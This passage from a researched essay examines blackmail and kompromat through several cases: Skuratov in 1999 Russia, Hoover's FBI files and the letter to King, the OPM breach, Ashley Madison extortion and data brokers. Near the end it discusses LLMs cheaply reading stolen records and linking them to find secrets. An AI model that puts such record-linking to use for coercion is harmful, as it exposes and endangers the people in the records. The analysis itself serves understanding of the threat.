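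Skuratov's own office seems to have supplied this market. In early 1999 his investigators and the FSB raided Atoll, a private security company that allegedly belonged to Berezovsky, to look for bugging equipment. A week later a journalist published transcripts of Berezovsky's phone calls with Yeltsin's daughter and said Atoll had recorded them. Knight thinks the journalist was getting secret documents from the investigators and the FSB. Berezovsky denied any connection with Atoll.

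The state later regained much of its lead as a source of compromising material. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist quoted in UCLA's *Who, us?* (2017), said that most of the embarrassing material now came from the security services, which leaked secret recordings to the media.

Officials can use such material without publishing it. In the 1990s a general who ran a regional anti-crime unit told Ledeneva that his men knew the addresses and contacts of criminal gangs, but that the gangs had protection from above. All his unit could do was "collect kompromat and wait for a good moment". In a secretly recorded conversation before Ukraine's 1999 election, President Kuchma ordered officials to tell the head of every collective farm that the state had enough evidence to jail them, and that they had to deliver the votes he needed.

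### Choy's theory

The interview with the general and the Kuchma recording both appear in *Kompromat* (Choy, 2020), a formal model by an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Choy asks why a state that is willing to blackmail its citizens doesn't just take what it wants from them. He answers that force works much better with public support. After the Easter Rising of 1916, most Irish people at first sided with the British government against the rebels, but public opinion turned against the government when it executed the rebels' leaders. Choy assumes that people like to see criminals punished, even if they gain nothing from it. A state that can prove someone's guilt can therefore punish that person more harshly.

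The players are a state and its citizens. Only an "extractive" state, which cares about its own revenue rather than its citizens' welfare, uses kompromat. The state first decides how much to spend on police, then announces its taxes and whether offenders can pay it to keep the evidence secret. Citizens then choose whether to break the law. Crime brings an offender a gain k, but if everyone commits crimes, each person's legal income y falls by a larger amount, m. The state can tax legal income only up to a share τ, its "fiscal capacity". Revealing evidence of a crime lets the state inflict an extra punishment π, so it can charge an offender up to π for silence, if the offender has that much.

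As an invented example, suppose y = 100, k = 10, m = 20 and π = 40, and the police catch one offender in four. The expected penalty is then 10, which equals the gain from crime. Citizens are indifferent between obeying and breaking the law, and in such cases Choy lets the state choose which they do. The state spends the same on police either way.

| Revenue per citizen, before police costs | State can tax 20% | State can tax 60% |
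|---|---|---|
| Deter crime: tax on an income of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Tolerate crime: tax on an income of 80 | 16 | 48 |
| Tolerate crime: payments for silence | 10 | 10 |
| Tolerate crime: total | 26 | 58 |

Tolerating crime costs the state τm in lost tax and brings in k, so it is worthwhile whenever τ is below k/m, which is 50 per cent with these numbers. A state that is bad at collecting taxes can therefore gain by tolerating crime.

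Choy predicts that kompromat states spend heavily on police and still have a lot of crime. They should be more tolerant of crime by the rich, who can pay more. They should also have either very weak or very strong police. Weak police cannot deter crime, so they might as well take the occasional payment. Very strong police are also possible because an offender can pay at most everything they own, and losing that may hurt less than prison. A state that takes payments can therefore catch more offenders without deterring crime. Since it does more policing, it gains more when policing gets cheaper.

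Choy thinks this explains why kompromat is so common in former Soviet countries. They inherited the KGB's staff and methods but almost no tax administration, and Russia didn't issue taxpayer numbers until 1998. AI software that searches bank records and messages for offences makes policing cheaper, which in Choy's model can lead an extractive state to stop deterring crime and start collecting from criminals.

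The payment in Choy's model can be political support as well as money, but the model does not cover a ruler choosing subordinates. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives but Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2022) considers a leader whose subordinates may not report honestly. A threat to release damaging material can make their reports more truthful, and both sides may be better off, which gives the leader a reason to prefer a subordinate with a secret. However, the material may leak by accident, and once people know that an organisation uses kompromat, working there may damage a person's reputation even if nothing leaks. Some subordinates who would have told the truth anyway may then tell the leader nothing.

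### How well the theory fits Skuratov

The Kremlin turned to blackmail because it couldn't lawfully dismiss Skuratov on its own, which fits Choy's premise that a state's own power has limits. The votes fit less well, because Choy expects disclosure to turn the public against the target, but Knight writes that the video won Skuratov sympathy in parliament and made Yeltsin look like a hypocrite. The senators also had their own interests. RFE/RL reported that most of the governors who spoke up for Skuratov were close to the Communist Party, and that some were themselves under investigation.

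The tape at first showed only sex, and Choy's theory is about crime. Skuratov's margin fell from 136 votes to 18 after Putin and the interior minister described the prostitutes as a bribe, which could fit that theory. But Yeltsin had been lobbying the governors in the meantime, and by October the margin had recovered to 46. Skuratov's support had collapsed by April 2000, after Putin's election, and no comparable new disclosure about Skuratov seems to explain the collapse.

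Choy also assumes that the state keeps its promises to the people it blackmails, because if it broke them, those people would stop committing the crimes it profits from. A reputation for keeping such promises requires a single state with a long time horizon. In 1999 Yeltsin was ill and near the end of his term, and the prosecutors, the Kremlin and the oligarchs were all collecting material on one another. By the time Skuratov withdrew his first resignation, rumours about the tape were all over Moscow, so resigning could no longer protect him much (in the earlier formula, r had risen towards q). He also expected the Federation Council to support him.

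### If everyone is compromised

On the day he resigned from parliament in July 2000, Berezovsky said that everyone in Russia "who did not spend the last decade staying in bed" had broken the law. If he was roughly right, news of another official's misconduct should shock nobody, and kompromat should be nearly useless. The authorities would instead coerce people through selective prosecution, enforcing widely broken laws only against those who had fallen out of favour.

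Skuratov's case supports this objection. Two private threats produced two resignation letters, but he tried to withdraw both. The broadcast didn't persuade the senators to dismiss him. A criminal case forced him out of his office. A deputy prosecutor opened it overnight on the Kremlin's orders, and the authorities later dropped it. Kuchma's officials, too, were to threaten the farm heads with jail rather than embarrassment.

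Choy's theory suggests in reply that prosecution and exposure support each other. Everyone may suspect that officials are corrupt, but jailing one causes less outrage if the state can show what that person did. On this view, the file matters even when its contents surprise nobody, because it makes an arbitrary punishment look deserved.

Corruption may have been too common in Russia to be shameful, but evidence of disloyalty could still be dangerous, even when it involved no crime. In 2023 someone leaked a phone call in which a well-known Russian music producer appeared to disparage the country's leaders. He tried to dismiss the recording as a fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected the Kremlin not to act, since acting would confirm that the recording was genuine, but thought that many in the elite would now censor themselves even among friends, for fear of being branded traitors.

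Even so, the objection seems mostly right about Russia in 1999, though selective prosecution also has limits. That summer the FSB began investigating a company owned by the wife of Moscow's mayor, Yury Luzhkov, a likely rival for the presidency. Luzhkov denounced the case on a friendly television channel, and within days prosecutors said there was no case against her. He was popular and had a large audience, advantages few officials have.

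The people who can threaten prosecution are mainly those who already control prosecutors and police. An AI system that finds some offence in almost anyone's records would be useful to them even in a country where nothing shocks the public. A plotter outside government could usually threaten only exposure, and would need to find a secret that somebody still cares about.

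## The FBI's secret files under J. Edgar Hoover

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI, the main federal police force and domestic intelligence agency of the United States, from 1924 until his death in May 1972. He had a nationwide staff to collect secrets. In those decades, the federal government dismissed employees for being gay, and exposure of an affair or an old link with communists could end a political career. Hoover did not control the courts, the newspapers or Congress, whereas Montesinos largely controlled their counterparts in Peru. Most of the evidence about Hoover's files comes from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church that examined the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

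### What the FBI collected

The FBI routinely kept information on politicians, according to the Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*. When voters elected a new governor or member of Congress, the Bureau ran a "name check", searching its general index for everything on file about that person. Field offices sent in summaries of what they had and later passed on any new allegations. The summaries went to Hoover and stayed with the Crime Records Division, which handled relations with Congress and the press. Thomas Bishop, a former head of the division, testified that it used them for "congressional liaison", which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI".

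A name check involved no new investigation, so the FBI passed on old allegations without verifying them. In 1960 a human relations council in Tennessee accused the FBI of racial discrimination. The Bureau looked up the council's directors and sent the attorney general derogatory personal claims about them, some dating from the late 1930s.

Presidents of both parties used the files. In the last days of the 1964 election campaign, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson asked for name checks on everyone in the Senate office of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater. In 1967 another aide obtained information on seven senators who had criticised the bombing of North Vietnam. Hoover also volunteered material. For example, he told Attorney General Robert Kennedy that a group planned to publish allegations about the private life of Kennedy's brother, the president.

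### The files in Hoover's office

The Bureau kept most of this material in its central files, but Hoover kept a much smaller set, marked "Official and Confidential", in his own office. Gale's published edition, *Official and Confidential Files of FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover*, contains 164 files of mostly derogatory material on figures such as John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr.

In 1975 FBI inspectors tried to find out what had happened to Hoover's papers, and the Church Committee published their report. The two assistants who looked after the "Official and Confidential" files said that people rarely consulted the files and, as far as they knew, did so only for official purposes. Mark Felt, a senior official, took charge of the files two days after Hoover died. When inspectors checked the files in January 1975, three folders were missing, each labeled with the name of a current or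 former FBI official.

One of the assistants, Helen Gandy, also spent about two months going through some 35 drawers of Hoover's personal correspondence, which FBI staff then destroyed. She said it contained no official papers. A truck driver insisted he had delivered 20 to 25 full filing cabinets to Hoover's house, but nobody else the inspectors interviewed remembered so many. The FBI was investigating itself, and the correspondence no longer exists, so nobody can check Gandy's account.

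### How politicians learned of the files

Politicians mostly heard about the files indirectly. Francis Biddle, an attorney general under Franklin Roosevelt, recalled in his memoirs that he enjoyed hearing the intimate details Hoover would share about other cabinet members. Biddle could easily have concluded that Hoover collected such details about him too. The warning to Robert Kennedy was a favour, but it also showed him that the Bureau had heard the allegations about his brother.

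Members of Congress also told one another about the files. Representative Andrew Young, a former aide to King, testified that new members learned at their orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. The Church Committee found a widespread and accurate belief that the FBI held derogatory information on politicians. Hoover therefore did not have to threaten members of Congress to make them cautious. A member with something to hide could not know whether the FBI had found it, and even a nearly empty file could intimidate someone who had never seen it.

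### The letter to Martin Luther King

The clearest threat in the surviving records was against Martin Luther King Jr., who held no public office. The House Select Committee on Assassinations investigated his murder in the late 1970s and described the FBI's campaign against him in a chapter available as the National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*. The FBI first investigated King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, because it suspected two of his advisers of being communists. In August 1963 the FBI's specialists reported that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence black Americans. Hoover rebuked them, and they reversed their view within days. By December they were discussing ways of "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader".

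Robert Kennedy had approved wiretaps on King's telephones that October. Hoover could authorise hidden microphones himself, and FBI agents placed them in King's hotel rooms. Collecting personal information that might damage King became a major aim of the surveillance.

In November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was "the most notorious liar" in the country. A few days later, on 21 November, the FBI sent King a tape of excerpts from its recordings and an unsigned letter (recounted by the historian Garrow in *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr*). The writer posed as a black American and called King a fraud. The historian Beverly Gage, who found an uncensored copy, says the word "evil" appears in it six times (quoted in WGBH's *FBI's Vicious Letter to King Holds Lessons on Surveillance, Hindsight*, 2014). The letter gave King 34 days to do the "one thing left" to do before the nation learned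 the truth about him. It did not name the act, but the House committee thought it clearly implied suicide.

The deadline fell on Christmas Day, 15 days after King was due to accept the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. The writer claimed to have chosen 34 days for a specific reason but did not say what it was.

Historians and investigators differ on how firmly to blame Hoover. The House committee found a copy of the letter in the files of William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division. Sullivan had admitted some involvement and testified that Hoover authorised the package, but by then the two had fallen out. The committee also received evidence that the package might have passed through a more senior official's office, in which case Hoover very likely knew in advance. It did not assign personal responsibility. Garrow (2019) writes that Hoover authorised the mailing.

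### Why the threat failed

King did not learn of the threat until the deadline had passed. The package sat at his organisation's office in Atlanta until his wife, Coretta Scott King, opened it in early January 1965. By then King had met Hoover in Washington on 1 December and later collected his prize. He and his colleagues guessed that the FBI had sent the tape, since few others could have made it. The package distressed him badly, but he went on with the voting-rights campaign he had just begun in Selma, Alabama, and in 1967 he came out against the Vietnam War.

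The threat would probably have failed even if King had opened the package on time. Hardly any secret is so damaging that a person would rather die than see it exposed (in the earlier formula, C was King's life). Obeying would not have kept the material secret either. The sender was anonymous and promised nothing, and the FBI was already spreading the material. That same month, it gave government officials a long document about King and briefed some of them in person.

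To carry out the threat, the FBI needed someone to publish the story. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* lists attempts to leak the recordings to reporters. Ben Bradlee, then head of *Newsweek*'s Washington bureau, said that Cartha DeLoach, the FBI official in charge of press relations, had offered him material from the recordings. DeLoach denied it. Journalists at several newspapers also said the FBI had approached them, but none published the material.

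Reporters in the 1960s seldom wrote about public figures' affairs. The FBI also made publication difficult by insisting that its friends in the press keep its role secret. An editor would have had to print a damaging claim without naming its source, or explain why somebody had bugged King's hotel room. The journalists' discretion protected King, but it also protected the FBI, because they kept quiet about its offers too. Bradlee told the acting attorney general, Nicholas Katzenbach, who warned Johnson, but the public did not learn of the letter until 1975.

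Some newspapers did accept other material from the Bureau. Its St. Louis office regarded the publisher of the *St. Louis Globe-Democrat* and one of his reporters as key outlets for stories it wanted in print, according to documents the House committee reviewed. The committee concluded that the FBI's use of the press had added to public hostility towards King. The FBI also interfered with his fundraising and tried to stop institutions from honouring him. In 1977 a Justice Department task force, quoted in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*, judged the campaign against him "very probably ... felonious".

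The media's reserve protected King, but it has since weakened. Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?* quotes a warning about domestic surveillance in an age of "less reserved mass media". A coercer today can also post a recording online without persuading an editor to publish it. Garrow notes that the FBI's recordings of King still exist and that a 1977 court order keeps them sealed until 31 January 2027.

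### Did the files change votes?

In April 1971 Hale Boggs, the Democratic majority leader in the House of Representatives, told his colleagues that their "very fear of speaking out" had helped a tyranny grow. He argued that fear of surveillance could take away politicians' freedom of action as easily as surveillance itself. Boggs was well placed to know what members said in private. But he was also quarrelling publicly with the FBI, and he did not name any vote that fear had changed.

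The Church Committee gives examples of FBI files on members of Congress, but none includes an explicit threat to expose someone over a vote. The FBI's use of its files against other critics is documented. Bishop, for example, admitted spreading derogatory personal information about a reporter who wrote critical stories about the Bureau.

The best evidence that FBI surveillance affected legislation comes from a case without blackmail. In 1961 and 1962 the Kennedy administration wanted Congress to change the quotas for sugar imports, and foreign governments were lobbying over them. The FBI tapped lobbyists' telephones and hid a microphone in a hotel room where the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee met foreign officials. It then told the administration which members of Congress were opposed and which might be persuaded. The FBI wrote in an internal assessment that the wiretaps had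 "contributed heavily" to the passage of the law. The Bureau had an interest in praising its own work, but knowing which members were undecided would have helped the administration win the vote.

The lack of documented threats to legislators is only weak evidence that Hoover made none. Someone who gives in to blackmail has good reason to hide it, a spoken hint leaves no record, and the destroyed correspondence may have contained evidence of threats. Still, the Church Committee had access to many internal FBI documents and questioned several of Hoover's former subordinates, some of whom were frank about other abuses. If the Bureau had regularly used secrets to coerce votes, the committee would probably have found at least one clear example.

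### Did they keep Hoover in office?

Hoover served under eight presidents. He was popular with the public for most of that time and useful to the White House, which may be enough to explain why he lasted. In 1964 Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. The FBI also gave Johnson political intelligence that year. The Church Committee concluded that such services strengthened the Bureau's position whichever party was in power.

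The services also gave Hoover leverage over the presidents who asked for them. In January 1967 a Johnson aide asked DeLoach to inquire discreetly into officials who had helped investigate Bobby Baker, a former Johnson aide, and into any links they had with Robert Kennedy. He said the president wanted no record of the request, but DeLoach made one. A president thinking of dismissing Hoover had to consider what Hoover might reveal about such requests, though revealing them would have incriminated the FBI. Montesinos similarly could not expose the people he filmed without incriminating himself.

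President Richard Nixon seems to have made this calculation. The FBI had tapped the telephones of 14 officials and three journalists for his administration, ostensibly to find the source of leaks. By the autumn of 1971 Nixon wanted Hoover to retire, but in a White House recording from October he worried that Hoover would bring down the temple and Nixon with it, and he left Hoover in place. Nixon had other reasons for caution, including Hoover's popularity with conservatives, but the recording is stronger evidence than Boggs's speech because in it a president explains his own decision. He seems to have feared exposure of what his administration had done at least as much as exposure of anything in his private life.

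### What Congress and the Justice Department changed

Hoover became director without a Senate vote, and no law limited how long he could stay. In 1968 Congress required Senate confirmation for his successors, and in 1976 it limited each director to a single ten-year term. The limit gives a director less time to build up files and favours. But a president can still dismiss a director early, as Donald Trump did with James Comey in 2017, so the limit does little to stop a director who collects damaging material to please the president.

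Congress also had no permanent committee clearly responsible for supervising intelligence work. The Senate created one in 1976 and the House in 1977. The Senate Intelligence Committee was soon questioning the attorney general about FBI break-ins. A committee with members from both parties is harder to intimidate than a single chairman.

The third weakness was that the FBI could investigate people who were not suspected of any crime, with little supervision from the Justice Department. The Church Committee found that attorneys general had allowed and even encouraged this, and presidents had benefited from it. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required specific facts before the FBI opened a full domestic security investigation, and had the Justice Department review such cases. Judges also gained a say over wiretaps and hidden microphones. The Supreme Court ruled in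 1972 that the government needed a warrant for wiretaps in domestic security cases, and a 1978 law required court orders for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

The Church Committee wanted Congress to write standards for the FBI into law. Congress debated a charter for the Bureau but never passed one, so many of the limits on its domestic investigations still come from guidelines that an attorney general can rewrite. These guidelines offer the least protection when the president and the attorney general want damaging information about an opponent.

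## The 2015 OPM breach and other large thefts of personal records

Hoover's FBI collected secrets through wiretaps, informers and its field offices. By 2014 the US government also held a much larger collection, mostly written by the people it described. Anyone who wants a security clearance (permission to see classified information) has to answer a long questionnaire about their past. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, stored the answers. In 2014 hackers copied background files on 21.5 million people, a theft US officials blame on China.

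### What the hackers took

The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. They identified four thefts, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016):

| When | What the hackers copied | How much |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2014 | Manuals and plans of OPM's computer systems | Unknown |
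| July–August 2014 | Background-investigation files | 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel records, from an Interior Department data centre | 4.2 million people |
| March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million people |

About 3.6 million people had both a background file and a personnel record stolen, so the total number of people affected is 22.1 million (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life*). Of the 21.5 million whose background files were stolen, 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners, according to an OPM announcement reproduced by HSDL, a digital library on homeland security. OPM at first thought the hackers had 1.1 million people's fingerprints, but raised the figure to 5.6 million after officials found archived records that nobody had analysed (Schumach,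 2015, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*).

Even these figures may be incomplete, because intruders were on the network from July 2012 but OPM only began logging the traffic in and out of its background-check system in March 2014. The hackers took manuals before then, and investigators will probably never know what else they took.

### What the form asks

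The questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), is 127 pages long. *Completing and Reviewing the Questionnaire for National Security Position SF-86*, a Defense Department guide, lists sections on money, illegal drugs, alcohol, police records, mental health, past homes and jobs, relatives, and foreign contacts. Many questions go back seven years, some ten, and others have no time limit, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance FAQs*. Applicants must disclose overdue debts and any financial trouble caused by gambling. The version in use at the time also asked whether they had consulted a professional about their mental health. Applicants also list their parents, siblings, children and in-laws, with each person's citizenship and address, and any foreigners they are close to. Investigators then interview people who know the applicant, and some of the stolen files included the investigators'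 notes.

The person has already given most of this information to their employer. An official who admitted using cocaine at 22 and got a clearance anyway has little to fear from a stranger who threatens to tell the government, which is partly why the government asks. In the earlier formula, this reduces E, the harm from exposure, to the reaction of a spouse, the neighbours or the press, though that harm may still be large.

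Some of the information in the files can still be used as leverage after disclosure. Interview notes may contain allegations that the applicant has never heard. OPM warns in the form's introduction that a deliberately false answer is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, so someone who can prove that an official lied on the form can threaten them with prosecution as well as embarrassment. A security service that learns that an analyst's brother lives in its country can threaten the brother, even if everybody already knows about him.

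### How OPM missed the second intruder

Government inspectors had warned OPM since 2005 that its systems were insecure, and in 2012 a federal cybersecurity team found malware on its servers, as The Register (2016) reports. Yet OPM spent only $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, or about 33 cents for each person whose background file the hackers copied. The $7 million was the least spent by any of the 24 agencies in a table that the House investigators published.

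In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security told OPM that an intruder was taking data from its network. OPM watched him for two months to learn what he was after. According to the House investigators' chronology, as reported by Krebs on Security (2016), OPM expelled him over a weekend in late May, when he came close to the security clearance files, in an operation it called the "Big Bang". But on 7 May a second intruder had logged in with the credentials of a contractor, KeyPoint, and installed a back door. OPM did not find the second intruder until April 2015. CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* says OPM was alerted by data flowing to an internet address registered to Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego.

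At the time, 99 per cent of users needed only a password to log in. The investigators concluded that a second form of identification would have delayed or reduced the theft. A Homeland Security official testified that encryption would not have helped much, because the intruder had a legitimate user's credentials. PBS, the US public broadcaster, reported that OPM's inspector general recommended shutting down some of the agency's networks in November 2014 because they were so vulnerable. The background files had already been stolen by then, but the personnel records and fingerprints had not.

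The House Oversight Committee called the breach preventable and accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage. OPM replied that the investigators had not given it enough credit for its improvements since the breach. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support the findings because he thought they included too little about contractors, whose credentials the second intruder had used to get in.

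### Who took the files, and what they did with them

The House investigators linked the intrusions to two hacker groups that security companies had tied to China, but did not formally accuse any country. According to ClearanceJobs, in 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, publicly blamed the Chinese government, which denied responsibility. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr listed the OPM breach among Chinese thefts of Americans' data, along with those from the health insurer Anthem, the Marriott hotel group and the credit-reporting agency Equifax (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*).

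The best-documented consequence is that the CIA withdrew some officers from the US embassy in Beijing. The CIA did its own background checks, so OPM's files generally included the embassy's genuine State Department employees but not its CIA officers. Chinese intelligence could therefore compare the stolen files with a list of embassy staff, and anyone missing from the files might be a spy. Officials told reporters that the withdrawal was a precaution, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, so it is evidence of what the CIA feared but doesn't prove that China had identified anyone. A more relaxed assessment, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, was that the United States could limit the damage because it knew what the hackers had taken, but the gap in OPM's logs weakens that argument.

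Reports of actual harm come from unnamed officials and are hard to connect to the OPM breach in particular. Two officials told the Los Angeles Times that foreign services had exposed a network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover agents. The newspaper's report, excerpted in Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*, described software that combined clearance applications with airline and medical insurance records.

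Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* cites former officials who said that, around 2013, Chinese operatives began to identify undercover CIA officers as soon as they landed in some African and European countries. The officials thought China had combined stolen travel and health data with US personnel records. The article also describes a case from about 2012, in which Chinese operatives tried to harass and entrap the wife of a US official while she was on a school trip to China with her children. That case comes closest to the coercion that people feared after the breach. But both episodes took place before the summer of 2014, when the hackers copied the background files. The operatives could have used data taken from OPM earlier, while nobody was keeping logs, but other stolen data would explain both episodes just as well.

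No case of blackmail based on the OPM files is publicly known. In September 2015 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that the agencies had so far seen no use of the data (testimony transcribed in emptywheel's *What If the Intelligence Community Is Looking for the Wrong Malicious Use*). A former CIA security director later told Federal News Network that she knew of no concrete evidence that anyone had become a target because of the breach. About ten years after the theft, ClearanceJobs quoted an expert who had still seen no sign of the data anywhere.

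As with Hoover's files, the lack of known blackmail cases is only weak evidence that there were none. If an official reported an approach, the investigation would probably be secret. An intelligence service would also have good reasons not to use the files for blackmail. People with clearances learn to report foreign approaches, so a clumsy threat could reveal what China had and who interested it. Recruiters can also use the debts listed in the files to decide whom to offer money instead of threatening them.

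Ordinary criminals do not seem to have used the data much either. In 2022 the government settled a lawsuit by making $63 million available to people who could show that the breach had cost them money. Claimants took only 7 per cent of it, according to *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (Dissent, 2025). Some victims may not have claimed because financial losses are hard to trace to one breach, but the low figure fits theft by spies better than theft by fraudsters.

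### Ashley Madison

Criminals made much quicker use of the records stolen in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating website for people looking for affairs. In July a group called the Impact Team threatened to publish the site's customer records unless its owner closed it. The owner refused, and in August the hackers put the details of about 36 million accounts online, many with real names, partial payment records and sexual preferences. Roughly 15,000 of the email addresses were on US government or military domains, but this is a poor count of the officials who used the site, because Ashley Madison did not verify addresses and anybody could have entered someone else's.

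Within days, strangers were emailing people on the list and threatening to tell their spouses unless they paid. The security journalist Brian Krebs described one demand for a little over one bitcoin, then worth about $225. Toshiro Nishimura, a researcher at the security company Cloudmark, searched Bitcoin's public ledger for payments that matched the exact sum demanded in another set of messages. Over about four days he found 67 suspicious payments worth just under $16,000, though some may have been unrelated transfers of the same amount. Nobody knows how many messages went out, but if there were only 100,000, fewer than one recipient in a thousand paid.

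It is understandable that so few paid, because the list was already public and a payment could buy little secrecy. Suppose five extortionists write to the same man, and each has a 10 per cent chance of telling his wife if he doesn't pay (these numbers are invented). If he ignores them all, the chance that at least one tells her is about 41 per cent. If he pays one and that one keeps his word, the chance is still about 34 per cent. He has spent $225 to lower his risk by less than seven percentage points. A frightened person might pay that much anyway, especially if only one message has arrived so far, but it is hard to imagine a judge changing a ruling for so little protection.

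The OPM files are better suited to serious coercion in this respect. As far as anyone knows, only one government and perhaps its partners hold them, so that government could credibly promise that a secret would go no further. It can also wait years for the right target, while the Ashley Madison extortionists had to collect before their victims' spouses searched the list. But the Ashley Madison leak exposed things that most users had told nobody, whereas people wrote their SF-86 answers for the government to read.

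Extortionists were still using the leak in early 2020. The security company Vade Secure found messages that quoted people's old Ashley Madison details and demanded about $1,000 in bitcoin.

### Phone networks, data brokers and a cartel's hacker

Phone companies' records can reveal affairs, illnesses and confidential sources even if nobody listens to the calls. Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers that US officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. The group took data on the calls of more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area, and could listen to the calls of a much smaller number, including people in both presidential campaigns. It also reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned whom the US government was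 watching. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 affected organisations in the United States and victims in 80 countries. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had broken into the email systems of congressional committee staff, and the following month an FBI official said the threat was ongoing. No public account connects these intrusions to a case of blackmail.

Some personal records can be bought. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on US military personnel from commercial data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, for as little as 12 cents a person. The data included home addresses, health conditions and financial details, and the brokers did little to check who the buyers were, even when the researchers used an Asian web domain. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have banned brokers from selling bulk sensitive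 data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, or to people and companies under their control. The threshold for bulk data is, for example, 10,000 people for health or financial records and 1,000 devices for precise locations. There is no minimum for data that a broker markets as linked to government employees. Sales to other foreign buyers require a contract that forbids passing the data on to the six countries. However, the rules do not stop an American from buying data on American officials, so they offer little protection against a plotter at home.

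A 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general describes a case in which such information led to deaths. In 2018 an informant told the FBI that Mexico's Sinaloa cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain records of calls and locations, and used the city's camera network to follow the official and identify the people they met. According to an FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and in some cases to kill them. Once the cartel knew who was meeting whom, it could coerce people with threats of violence, without knowing anything shameful about the official or the informants.

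### How joining records reveals more

The cartel's hacker needed phone records to work out which passers-by on camera mattered, and camera footage to see the faces of the people at a meeting. Large stolen datasets also become more useful when combined with other sources. PBS reported that Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the OPM data was more compromising in combination with other information.

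As an invented example, take a Treasury official who has a clearance, and three sets of records:

| Source | What it contains | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance form | He reports no gambling problems and no overdue debts | It is true |
| Credit agency | He borrowed $60,000 against his house | He repaired the roof |
| Hotel group | He spent 14 single nights at a casino hotel in a year | He was travelling for work |

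Each record looks ordinary, but together the three suggest that he gambles with borrowed money and may have lied about it on the form, which would be a crime. Someone would discover this only by connecting all three to the same man and noticing that they conflict.

The accusation could also be wrong. Perhaps his mother lives in a nursing home near the hotel, and he borrowed the money to pay for her care. A search across many people would produce a lot of these mistakes. Suppose the data covers a million officials, one in a thousand has a secret gambling problem, and the software finds all of them but also flags one in 200 innocent officials. It would make 1,000 correct accusations and about 5,000 false ones, so five out of six targets would be innocent. A blackmailer who threatened them all would mostly be threatening innocent people, who have every reason to report the threat. Someone still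 has to check the accusations, and better software helps only if other records can settle the question.

Matching records to the right person can also cause errors. OPM and Equifax both held Social Security numbers, which link records reliably. A hotel booking usually has only a name and some contact details, and a common name can belong to thousands of Americans.

### Why old records keep their value

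Stolen personal records can stay useful for decades because people can't change their fingerprints, medical history or relatives the way they can change a password. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the OPM files would be useful to China until the people in them "age off". Someone who filled in the form at 25 in 2014 could still be working for the government in the late 2040s. DiMolfetta points out that a junior employee's file may become far more valuable after a promotion. A coercer who wants leverage over a general can therefore look for it in records stolen when that general was a lieutenant.

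The tools for using the files also improve. Schumach said in 2015 that there were few ways to misuse fingerprints, but technology could change that. Barr said the stolen data could help China develop AI tools and compile information on intelligence targets.

For the background files, AI probably matters most because it can read them cheaply. In 2015, ordinary database software could already search the form's fixed answers and find everyone who reported a debt or a relative in Shanghai. Investigators' interview notes were harder to search, because the useful detail might be a former neighbour's vague remark about money or drinking. At half an hour per file, one person would need about 5,400 working years to read all 21.5 million files. An LLM can read the same text for a small fraction of the cost, so notes that nobody had time to read in 2015 may be worth reading now.

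Some records lose value with age. People pay off debts, divorce, retire and die, and having tried marijuana when young is less embarrassing than it was in 2014. Newer stolen data can update some of these records by showing whether a debt is still unpaid or a relative has moved.

The government has mainly helped the victims by providing identity protection, which includes credit monitoring and identity theft insurance. Congress required at least ten years of it, and OPM planned to end the service on 30 September 2026. In August, Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton proposed extending it for life. Credit monitoring can alert officials to bank accounts opened in their names, but it can't detect attempts to coerce them through their relatives.

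## The Enron experiment: what it costs an AI model to find secrets in email

An LLM could read the OPM investigators' notes far more cheaply than people could, but a coercer also needs it to recognise a secret among ordinary remarks. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities tested this ability in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), using about half a million emails that 150 Enron employees had sent or received. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its emails later became public.

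### Many victims or close attention to each

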